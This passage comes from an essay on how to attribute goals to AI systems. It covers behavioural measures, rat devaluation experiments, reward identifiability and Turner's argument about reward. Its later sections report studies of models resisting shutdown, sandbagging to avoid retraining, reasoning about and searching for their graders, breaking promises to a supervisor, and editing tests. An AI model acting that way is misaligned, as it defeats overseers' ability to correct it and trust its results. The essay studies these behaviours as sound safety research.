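The second case replaces the mouse with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its only possible behavior is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already handle this case. The upper bound leads to the same result, since a system with only one option can score at most ln 1 = 0.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's harder example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. They say that whether the zero-influence result applies depends on how one sets up the model. If the model includes a causal path from the mouse's move to its position and from there to the utility, the result does not apply as stated, but the definition still gives a score of zero. Every policy has the same average utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, and the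 goal predicts no better than guessing. The score can be positive only if the modeller assigns different utilities to different ways of falling in, which would be a different goal.

### Weak ability and weak motivation

The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may have a good one and not care much about the cheese. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural definitions that conflate having a goal with being able to achieve it, though they allow that a measure that accounts for ability might help.

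Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose such a measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The full-use return is what the agent would achieve on average if it made full use of its relevant capabilities. A GD of 1 means the agent made full use of them, and 0 means it did no better than acting at random. Suppose separate tests show that the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on 80% of the time. Random choice finds the cheese half the time, so GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If the mouse can smell the right side 95% of the time, GD = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.67.

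The full-use return is the difficult quantity to estimate. Everitt and colleagues do so by breaking a task into subtasks and testing a model on each separately. In one of their tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of one block. The researchers then simulate 10,000 towers by adding errors from this test to the true heights and choosing the two blocks with the largest resulting heights. The average height of these towers is their estimate of the full-use return.

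In three other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In one they only had to name the best division, in another they also had to build it, and in the hardest they also had to measure the blocks. In the building tasks, the environment sometimes replaced an action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their capabilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. After measuring each block once, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a note that it should probably take more measurements, but it continued without taking any.

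The score measured something different from success at the task. No model was perfect at planning and building the towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on that task because they did about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when it only had to build, but no better than the others at the whole task, so its score was lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property. These systems are now old, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current models.

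A low score could have other causes. Everitt and colleagues tested whether long conversations were the problem by taking the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it stayed well below the full-use level. A model may also do worse because it doesn't see how the subtasks fit together, although the transcripts suggested that this was rare.

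The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, which is a more serious difficulty for attributing goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the tower goal or strong pursuit of brevity. Low effort on the separate tests is also a problem, because it makes a model appear less capable than it is and so makes its score on the main task too high.

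### The same score for both lamp networks

The planner and the lookup network have the same MEG for every utility function, because the formula uses nothing about the network except its policy. The method of Orseau and colleagues also gives both the same odds of being an agent, since it uses only their inputs and outputs. The measure of Everitt and colleagues requires an estimate of each network's capabilities, but if that estimate also comes from behaviour on the track, it will be the same for both.

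Dennett would not count this as a fault. Besides the frames with printed bars, he made some by starting with a blurred scatter of dots and repeatedly letting small groups of neighbouring dots take the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although no step of the process drew a bar. He argues that even an observer with good evidence about which process made a frame can reasonably ignore that evidence and use the shortest description. In his view, a rule that describes someone's thinking need not be explicitly represented in them, any more than a bird's wing has to represent the principles of aerodynamics. This position is reasonable for descriptive objectives, but it means good compression alone can't show that an objective is causally operative.

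A compression test could also use the system's internals instead of its behavior. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having it, and argues that a short program can compute the interpretation when the system clearly has the pattern. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input. Either approach could in principle distinguish two networks with the same policy.

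Behaviour can still support a conclusion about the mechanism if the observer knows how large the network is. On a track of 1,000 cells, a lookup network needs a million units, one for each pair of positions. If a network of a few hundred units goes to the lamp from everywhere on that track, it cannot be a lookup network and must be using some regularity in the task. This does not show whether any part of the network represents the lamp.

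## Counterfactual behaviour as a test of a goal

Compression scores depend on what a system did, whereas another criterion concerns what it would do if circumstances changed. On this criterion, a system has a goal G if its actions would change suitably when G stopped being worth having, or when the actions stopped affecting G. For example, an animal that presses a lever to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once food arrives just as often without pressing.

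Psychologists who study animal learning test both conditions in the laboratory. In *outcome devaluation*, they make the outcome unattractive and see whether the animal still works for it. In *contingency degradation*, they leave the outcome attractive but break its dependence on the action.

### Devaluation in rats

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing produces it, which psychologists call a goal-directed action. Alternatively, it may press out of habit, because past rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. A habit can operate without any information about what pressing leads to.

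*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets before an injection of lithium chloride made them ill, and after several such pairings they ate fewer pellets. A second group ate pellets and became ill at separate times. When the rats had the lever again, the first group pressed it less than the second.

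Both groups had the same history of rewarded pressing, so a pure habit should have been equally strong in both. The final test had to be run without pellets, because otherwise a rat acting from habit could have discovered during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

The amount of training affects the result. Adams found that moderately trained rats were sensitive to devaluation and overtrained rats were not, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. But long training doesn't always remove this sensitivity. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some.

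If an animal keeps pressing a lever after the outcome is devalued, the experimenter has to check that the outcome really lost its value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing after devaluation but visited the food tray less, so the devaluation had worked and the pressing was habitual.

Experiments by Balleine and colleagues show that a single test can mislead in either direction. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever (or the reverse), for a sucrose solution. Eight rats were injected with lithium chloride straight after the sucrose session, and the other eight six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than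 the others.

The first action may have been goal-directed rather than a habit, even though it did not change. In another experiment, all the rats had the immediate injection, and half of them then tasted sucrose again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less than the others. Balleine and colleagues propose that a rat has to experience the sucrose as unpleasant before its new value can affect an early step in the sequence. They attribute the drop in the second action to a different process, a conditioned reaction to nearby signs of reward. Whether an action changes when the outcome loses value is therefore not enough to establish whether the action is goal-directed.

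Contingency degradation changes the other condition. Suppose a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, so that a pellet is equally likely in any second, with or without a press. A hungry rat still wants pellets but gains nothing by pressing, so a goal-directed rat should press less. Because pellets keep arriving during the change, new learning is harder to exclude than in a devaluation test.

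Neither network on the lamp track would pass these tests. If someone moves the lamp, both the planner and the lookup network steer the agent to its new position. But neither has an input indicating whether the lamp is still worth reaching or what effect its outputs have. If an engineer reversed the controls, so that the output +1 moved the agent left, both networks would move the agent away from the lamp to the end of the track. Although the planner represents the lamp's position and uses it, its behaviour would count as a habit under the criteria used in the rat experiments.

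Rats can also learn between training and testing, whereas a trained network's weights are normally fixed. A test must therefore convey any change through the network's inputs, because how the network would behave after retraining is a different question.

### Identifying a reward by changing the environment

Under strong assumptions, an observer who can alter the environment freely can learn which goal an agent has. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about rewards into two parts. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far. *Representational unidentifiability* remains in every possible environment, such as when two rewards differ only by a positive scale factor or by a constant added to every state's reward.

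In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value *y* and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In one maze, the agent goes to *y* if *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4. This behaviour also shows roughly how much it values each square.

Amin and Singh prove a general result for an observer who can freely choose how actions move the agent between states. The observer first finds the agent's favourite state by pairing states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the other state, so its choice reveals which it prefers. One environment can contain many pairs, and each environment halves the number of candidates. The same method finds the agent's least favourite state.

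Next, the observer sets the worst state's reward to 0 and the best state's to 1, and uses gambles to measure the rewards of the other states. In each of these states, the agent can stay for good or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability *q* and to the worst with probability 1 − *q*. If the state's reward is 0.3, the agent stays when *q* is below 0.3 and gambles when *q* is above 0.3. Each choice halves the range in which the reward can lie, and one environment can test all the states at once.

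The number of environments needed grows only as log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states, it takes about seven environments to find the state with the highest reward, another seven to find the one with the lowest, and ten more to estimate every other state's reward to within about 0.001.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is optimal in every environment, including unfamiliar ones, and so must know how each of them works. A network that simply fails in a strange environment would seem to have chosen the result.
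- The same reward applies everywhere and depends only on the state. If it could depend on transitions, potential shaping would survive any change in the dynamics as long as the discount rate stayed the same.
- The reward isn't constant, because the zero reward fits the results of any number of experiments.
- The observer sees what the agent would do in every state.

The assumption of optimality also excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, which the experiments themselves could not do.

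Because real observers have less control, Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid. They propose choosing each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. In their simulations, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With only one maze, even the best method they tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it estimated worst.

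### Shutdown tests and the motive for resisting

Language models accept new information in words, so an experimenter can change what is at stake for them by editing a prompt. *Stated values revealed habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends thinking of models' measured tendencies as habits rather than values. Devaluation was designed to answer this kind of question about a particular behaviour.

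It can be hard to identify a model's goal from its behaviour. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown. It is disputed whether their goal was to survive or to finish the maths.

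Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by changing the instructions in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs with compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, shutdown before the task is finished | 7% |
| Advance notice that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
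| Clear statement that the shutdown instruction has priority over all others | 100% |
| The same priority, and a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

Any action other than an immediate move to the step that triggered the shutdown counted as non-compliance. The 93% non-compliance rate in the original condition therefore includes runs in which the model tried to submit answers early or save work. In every non-compliant run with advance notice, the model's written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or keeping its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs under the last three conditions.

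The last condition is the best evidence against a survival goal, because a model protecting itself would have had the same reason to resist as before. Shutdown still ends the model's run but no longer interferes with the maths, and the model stops resisting without being told what to prioritise.

The warning about replacement is a weaker test, because the priority instruction had already raised compliance to 100%. Any wish to survive was too weak to override a clear instruction, but a mild wish could have gone unnoticed. Adding the same warning to the condition with 84% compliance would have given a mild wish more chance to affect behaviour. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival remains possible and says the environment is too noisy to measure one.

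Palisade found in a follow-up that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found Palisade's wording less effective than their own. Palisade had not claimed that the models had a general survival drive, so the two groups disagree more about how reliably instructions remove the behaviour than about its cause.

A critic in the discussion below Google DeepMind's post argued that "ambiguity" was the wrong explanation. Almost any task is easier to finish if the system keeps running, so a capable system will tend to avoid shutdown whatever its task is, an idea known as *instrumental convergence*. An explicit instruction may outweigh such reasoning without removing it. A participant replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general tendency to self-preservation that training has instilled, and that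 the experiment gave no evidence of the latter.

The experiment supports that distinction, since a model should stop valuing survival when the task ends if survival was only a means to completing it, but not if survival was a goal in itself. The critic's worry doesn't depend on the distinction, because a model could conclude anew in each task that staying on is useful. The remaining disagreement is about control. If models get their goals from the prompt, a general instruction to accept shutdown may be enough, but the critic doubts that developers can anticipate every harmful subgoal with such instructions.

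### What a change of prompt changes

*How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, March 2026) reported a similar result for deliberate underperformance. Models read a document stating that a score above 50% on an arithmetic test would prevent their deployment and lead to retraining to remove knowledge. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, it often took a sentence about deciding whether to deploy it as a sign that the user wanted a low score. The rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2% in two rewritten versions, and similar changes cut o3's rate from 31.6% to zero.

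Gerson and Aditya concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. But the rewrites also made the threat less prominent. One put it under a heading with an instruction to ignore it, and the other moved it to a list of past changes at the bottom of the file. Either a better understanding of the user or less attention to the threat could explain why the models underperformed less.

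In a companion post, *Why did my model do that*, the same researchers, Aditya and Gerson, call changing the prompt or environment their most effective way of checking a hypothesis about motive, but warn that it can be hard to tell what a change actually alters. A critic in the comments disputed the explanation that o3 was confused. Aditya and Gerson replied that they were less confident about o3, whose full reasoning they couldn't read, and regretted wording the conclusion so strongly.

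One motive can also mask the effect of another. Aditya and Gerson asked the language model Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and the model disclosed concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced this to 35%, and also removing several other possible reasons for disclosure reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference while the stronger reasons were present, but it did once they were removed. Testing that change alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that the country was irrelevant.

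A larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), collected over 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 environments, each with an opportunity to act against people's wishes. It independently varied 12 factors, including whether the model was under threat and whether the forbidden action would achieve anything. These two factors closely correspond to the value and contingency tests. A model's interference is better evidence of self-preservation if it happens only when it would save the model.

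Neither factor was among the four with the largest effects, which were giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's goals, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where the study was done, reports an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for a stated goal or a goal conflict, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. According to the summary, nobody yet knows why a conflict has this effect. The model may be pursuing its own goal, or the conflict may merely draw its attention to the forbidden action.

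Järviniemi and colleagues also identify a selection bias. If researchers adjust a scenario with a threat until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because they selected the original scenario for its unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues faced this risk because their first environments produced almost no forbidden behaviour, and they had to adjust the environments until some appeared. They reduced the risk by testing their adjustments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

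*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rates self-preservation "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. None of the studies scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use.

### Recognised tests and lookup tables

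A test of motive works only if the model interprets the situation roughly as the experimenter intends. If the model thinks it is solving a puzzle, its behaviour reveals little about what it would do if its survival were at stake. In 33% of its non-compliant runs under the original instructions, Gemini considered in its reasoning the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With advance notice, there were fewer non-compliant runs, and it considered this possibility in 89% of them.

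A model that recognises an artificial setting doesn't always change its behaviour. Aditya and Gerson distinguish *simulation awareness*, in which a model notices that the setting seems artificial, from *evaluation awareness*, in which it infers what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance at almost the same rate whether or not it mentioned a test in its reasoning. But this comparison misses any suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

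A system can pass without having the goal even if it does not detect that it is being tested. Suppose the lamp track has one signal for whether the lamp is worth reaching and another for whether the controls are reversed. This gives 25 × 2 × 2 = 100 situations, and a lookup network with 100 units can store a suitable action for each. A large enough table can pass any finite set of tests in this way, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations using such a table.

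But as with longer tracks, the table soon becomes too big for a network of limited size, since 30 independent yes-or-no signals already give about a billion situations. The lookup objection is therefore strongest against a fixed set of tests, because training could have instilled each answer separately. It is much weaker if the observer draws the changes at random from a large range after training.

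## Causes in training and causes at run time

If a lookup network passes a counterfactual test, it does so because training rewarded the answers it stores. The goal caused this behaviour only by shaping the network's weights. A goal is a causally operative objective only if it causes behaviour at run time, which happens when the network uses a representation of the goal to compute an action.

### Structuring and triggering causes

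The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) gives terms for this difference in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*. A *triggering cause* is an event that comes before an effect that regularly follows it, and a *structuring cause* is an event that makes a triggering cause have that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a thermostat. A fall in temperature below 68 °F triggers the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The thermostat does so because somebody wired it to the heater.

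When the planner on the lamp track steps right from cell 1, the triggering cause is its input, the pair of numbers (1, 4). The reward it received in training is a structuring cause. Once the weights and the input are fixed, the training objective makes no further difference to the action, and so the weights and input *screen off* the objective:

P(action | weights, input, training objective) = P(action | weights, input)

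An engineer who has the planner's weights can work out its next step without knowing whether training used the lamp reward or the shaped reward. For someone who can't interpret the weights, the training objective is still useful evidence, because it makes some weights more likely than others. The equation assumes that training has stopped. If a system keeps adjusting its weights while it acts, new rewards continue to change its behaviour.

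Dretske wanted to show that what an internal state represents can help explain behaviour. On his account, a state represents something if learning recruited it to cause a movement because it indicated that thing. Ludwig objects that the state represents the thing only after learning has linked it to the movement, so what it represents can't explain why the link exists. He also imagines someone who has existed for only five minutes and so has no history of learning. We would still explain that person's actions by their reasons.

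If an engineer set the planner's weights by hand, no reward would have shaped them, but the planner would still use the lamp's location to choose its moves. Whether a network uses a representation at run time therefore depends on how the network works now, even if its history helps determine what the representation is about.

### Three ways of using reward

A *Q-network* estimates the return from each available action, assuming the agent acts well afterwards. At run time, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. On the lamp track, with the agent in cell 1 and the lamp in cell 4, a fully trained Q-network gives 8.10 for a step right, 7.29 for staying and 6.56 for a step left. If an engineer adds 2 to the estimate for a step left, it becomes 8.56 and the agent steps left.

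The value estimates are therefore causes at run time, but the reward is not. If reaching the lamp stops earning a reward, the estimates stay the same until training resumes. The Q-network also doesn't have to compute its estimates from a representation of the lamp. It could instead store 75 numbers, one for each of three actions in 25 situations.

An *actor-critic* system has an actor, which outputs action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates the return from the current state. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic predicted and less probable if it turns out worse. Suppose the critic values cell 1 at 8.10 and cell 0 at 7.29. A step left from cell 1 to cell 0 gives no reward, and the discounted value of cell 0 is 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. This is 1.54 less than the critic predicted, so training makes the step less probable. After training, the actor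 can run alone, so an engineer could delete the critic, or make it output −100 for every cell, without changing how the agent moves.

The actor and critic often share their early layers, which makes the distinction less clear. Training then adjusts the shared layers partly to improve the critic's predictions, and the actor computes its action from the same activations. Deleting the critic's output still doesn't change the action, but the shared layers may contain information about value. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of activations, could find that information whether or not the actor uses it. To test whether the actor uses it, an engineer would have to alter the information and see whether the action changes.

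The way a system runs can also matter more than the way it was trained. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has a network with one output for promising moves and another for the likely result of the game. Its search uses both. If the program skipped the search and always played the move the first output rated highest, the predicted result would no longer affect play, although the weights would be the same.

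Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a separate network that has learned from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. At deployment, the language model usually runs without the reward model, so deleting the reward model would not change its answers. Some systems keep the reward model, for example to choose which of 16 answers from the language model to send to the user. The scores then affect the system's output at run time, but they still do not affect what the language model writes.

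### Turner's argument about reward

Even if nothing computes a reward at run time, a network might have learned to represent reward and pursue it. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward will probably not be the main goal of trained agents. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. The definition is behavioural, and Turner says that a reward optimizer need not explicitly represent reward.

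Turner's first premise is that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but does not give the network information about which outcomes are good. This describes policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. He contrasts these methods with value iteration, an algorithm that passes the value of a rewarding state back to every state from which the agent could reach it. With enough repetition, value iteration would send an agent across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

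Turner next assumes that training tends to build on the computations a network already uses. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a can, and does so by recognising trash and moving its arm, training should strengthen those abilities rather than thoughts about reward. The original essay made the stronger claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. Turner withdrew that claim in November 2022 because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general.

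Turner also assumes that a network has no particular tendency to think about reward early in training. He asks why a robot working in a blue room would start thinking about reward any more than about the blue wall. This premise is weakest for language models, which are trained on text about reward and grading before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. He also considers the objection that if a network is trained on many tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, thoughts about reward could help with all of them, while thoughts about mazes help with only one. He replies that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities for other reasons.

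The last premise is that an agent will protect its existing goals. By the time the robot understands that a button delivers its reward, it already aims to put away trash. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so it leaves the button alone. This assumes the robot has a fairly coherent goal and the foresight to defend it, and a collection of heuristics might have neither. Quintin Pope says in a footnote that such an agent would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone else from changing its goals.

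One reply to Turner is that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it. He answers that evolution selected animals for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as the red colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. This undermines the inference that a trained agent will seek reward, and equally the inference that it will pursue the intended task. Turner still expects intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, as a secondary motive.

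### Agents that adapt when consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped to the side it didn't choose, a mouse that knew this would go left.

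Another intervention shows whether the mouse values its position or uses it only to get cheese. The experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only because of the cheese.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues consider this an advantage over compression tests, which are based only on a system's actual behavior and might classify the rock as an agent.

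To count as an agent, a system must be able to adapt when the effects of its actions change. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy is frozen.

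Neither lamp network is an agent by this definition, because neither adapts when an engineer reverses the controls after training. If the engineer reverses them before training, both networks learn the opposite outputs. The definition therefore gives the same result for the planner and the lookup network. It identifies what Dretske calls a structuring cause, and the goal-directedness it identifies belongs to the training process as much as to either network.

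The choice of variables can also change the result. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in an actor-critic system. The critic adapts to changes in how actions affect the world, and the actor adapts to the critic. Someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

A more practical case is a recommendation system that developers reward for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Developers commonly fit the user model to records of past clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, those records would differ, and so would the user model and the trained policy. The way recommendations change people's opinions therefore helps shape the policy, whether or not the policy represents anyone's opinions. An earlier analysis, by contrast, had concluded that such a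 system has no incentive to change people's opinions.

Some networks can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that an action now has a different effect, and the same is true of a language model. If a model is told in its prompt that the "save" command now deletes files, and it stops using the command, it has changed its behaviour with its weights fixed. A frozen language model can therefore meet the definition for changes described in its input.

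### Models that represent their grader

A training objective becomes a run-time cause when a model represents how it is trained or graded and acts on that representation. The weights and input still screen off the objective from the model's behavior, because the objective influences behavior only through them. The representation may also be wrong, in which case the model acts on an objective it was never trained on.

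*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports on a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Metagaming here means reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario a model is in. During this stage, metagaming increased on both alignment tests and engineering tasks, even in some settings where total reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often.

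The increase in the model's reasoning about being evaluated depended on the incentives. This reasoning increased over training in one test, where the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold would block it.

Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down. They also say reading the reasoning does not directly reveal why the model misbehaved.

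Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve information in a prompt or recognise a test.

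The documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences because simpler trials had failed. In one trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. With opposite preferences, a model could not follow the grader by assuming that the leadership agreed. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

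Højmark and colleagues tested o3 at two points in its reinforcement learning. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. They measured how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader believed to reward completion | Promise broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
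|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The two late copies had the same reinforcement learning history and the same real graders. The difference between 87% and 9% therefore comes from how the documents changed their weights, not from the objective that had trained them. The 87% was close to the rate before either copy read any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar pattern.

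Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, using every possible pair of four authorities. Over training, the model became more likely to side with the grader, while results for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. This suggests that the late model's larger response was not simply due to greater susceptibility to documents of any kind.

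They then applied the method to models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

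Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four evaluations it found that a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Training on the documents could also have changed more than beliefs, and they say that changing a prompt might carry the same risk. The evidence about o3 comes from one training run without safety training, and mostly from short coding tasks.

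These results don't settle whether o3 was a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The late model broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so it could have been pursuing either reward or task completion. A better test would make reward conflict with the user's request. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked for illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The late model did what the grader rewarded. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model increasingly favoured hints about reward over direct instructions during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities.

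Alternatively, the models may have a habit of doing whatever seems to be graded, rather than a goal of being graded well. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, suggests that a Claude Opus model was acting on an overpowering urge rather than pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. An urge to do whatever graders reward could explain the drop from 87% to 9%, though a fixed urge to finish tasks would not. Devaluation would help to distinguish a habit from a goal. For example, researchers could convince a model that nobody will use its grade and see whether it still follows the grader.

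Evidence from inside a model bears more directly on whether its representation of the grader affects its actions. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, in which probes found different internal representations for environments that were easier or harder to cheat in. Researchers then altered the model's activations to counteract its representation of the grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. Almost any disruption to a model could lower its reward, so a change in behaviour that fits what the representation is supposed to be about would be stronger evidence.

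## When a network represents a goal

A pattern of activations represents a network's goal only if it carries information about the goal and later computation uses that information. That computation must also treat the goal as an outcome to bring about, not just as a fact. A pattern can therefore vary with a network's supposed goal without representing it.

### Information and use

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". On the loosest usage, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. On this usage, a representation can't be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses with prisms that flip the image will reach to the wrong side of an object, but their visual system still carries as much information about the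 object's position as before. It should be possible for a goal representation to be wrong, for example by sending an agent to a cell that the lamp has left.

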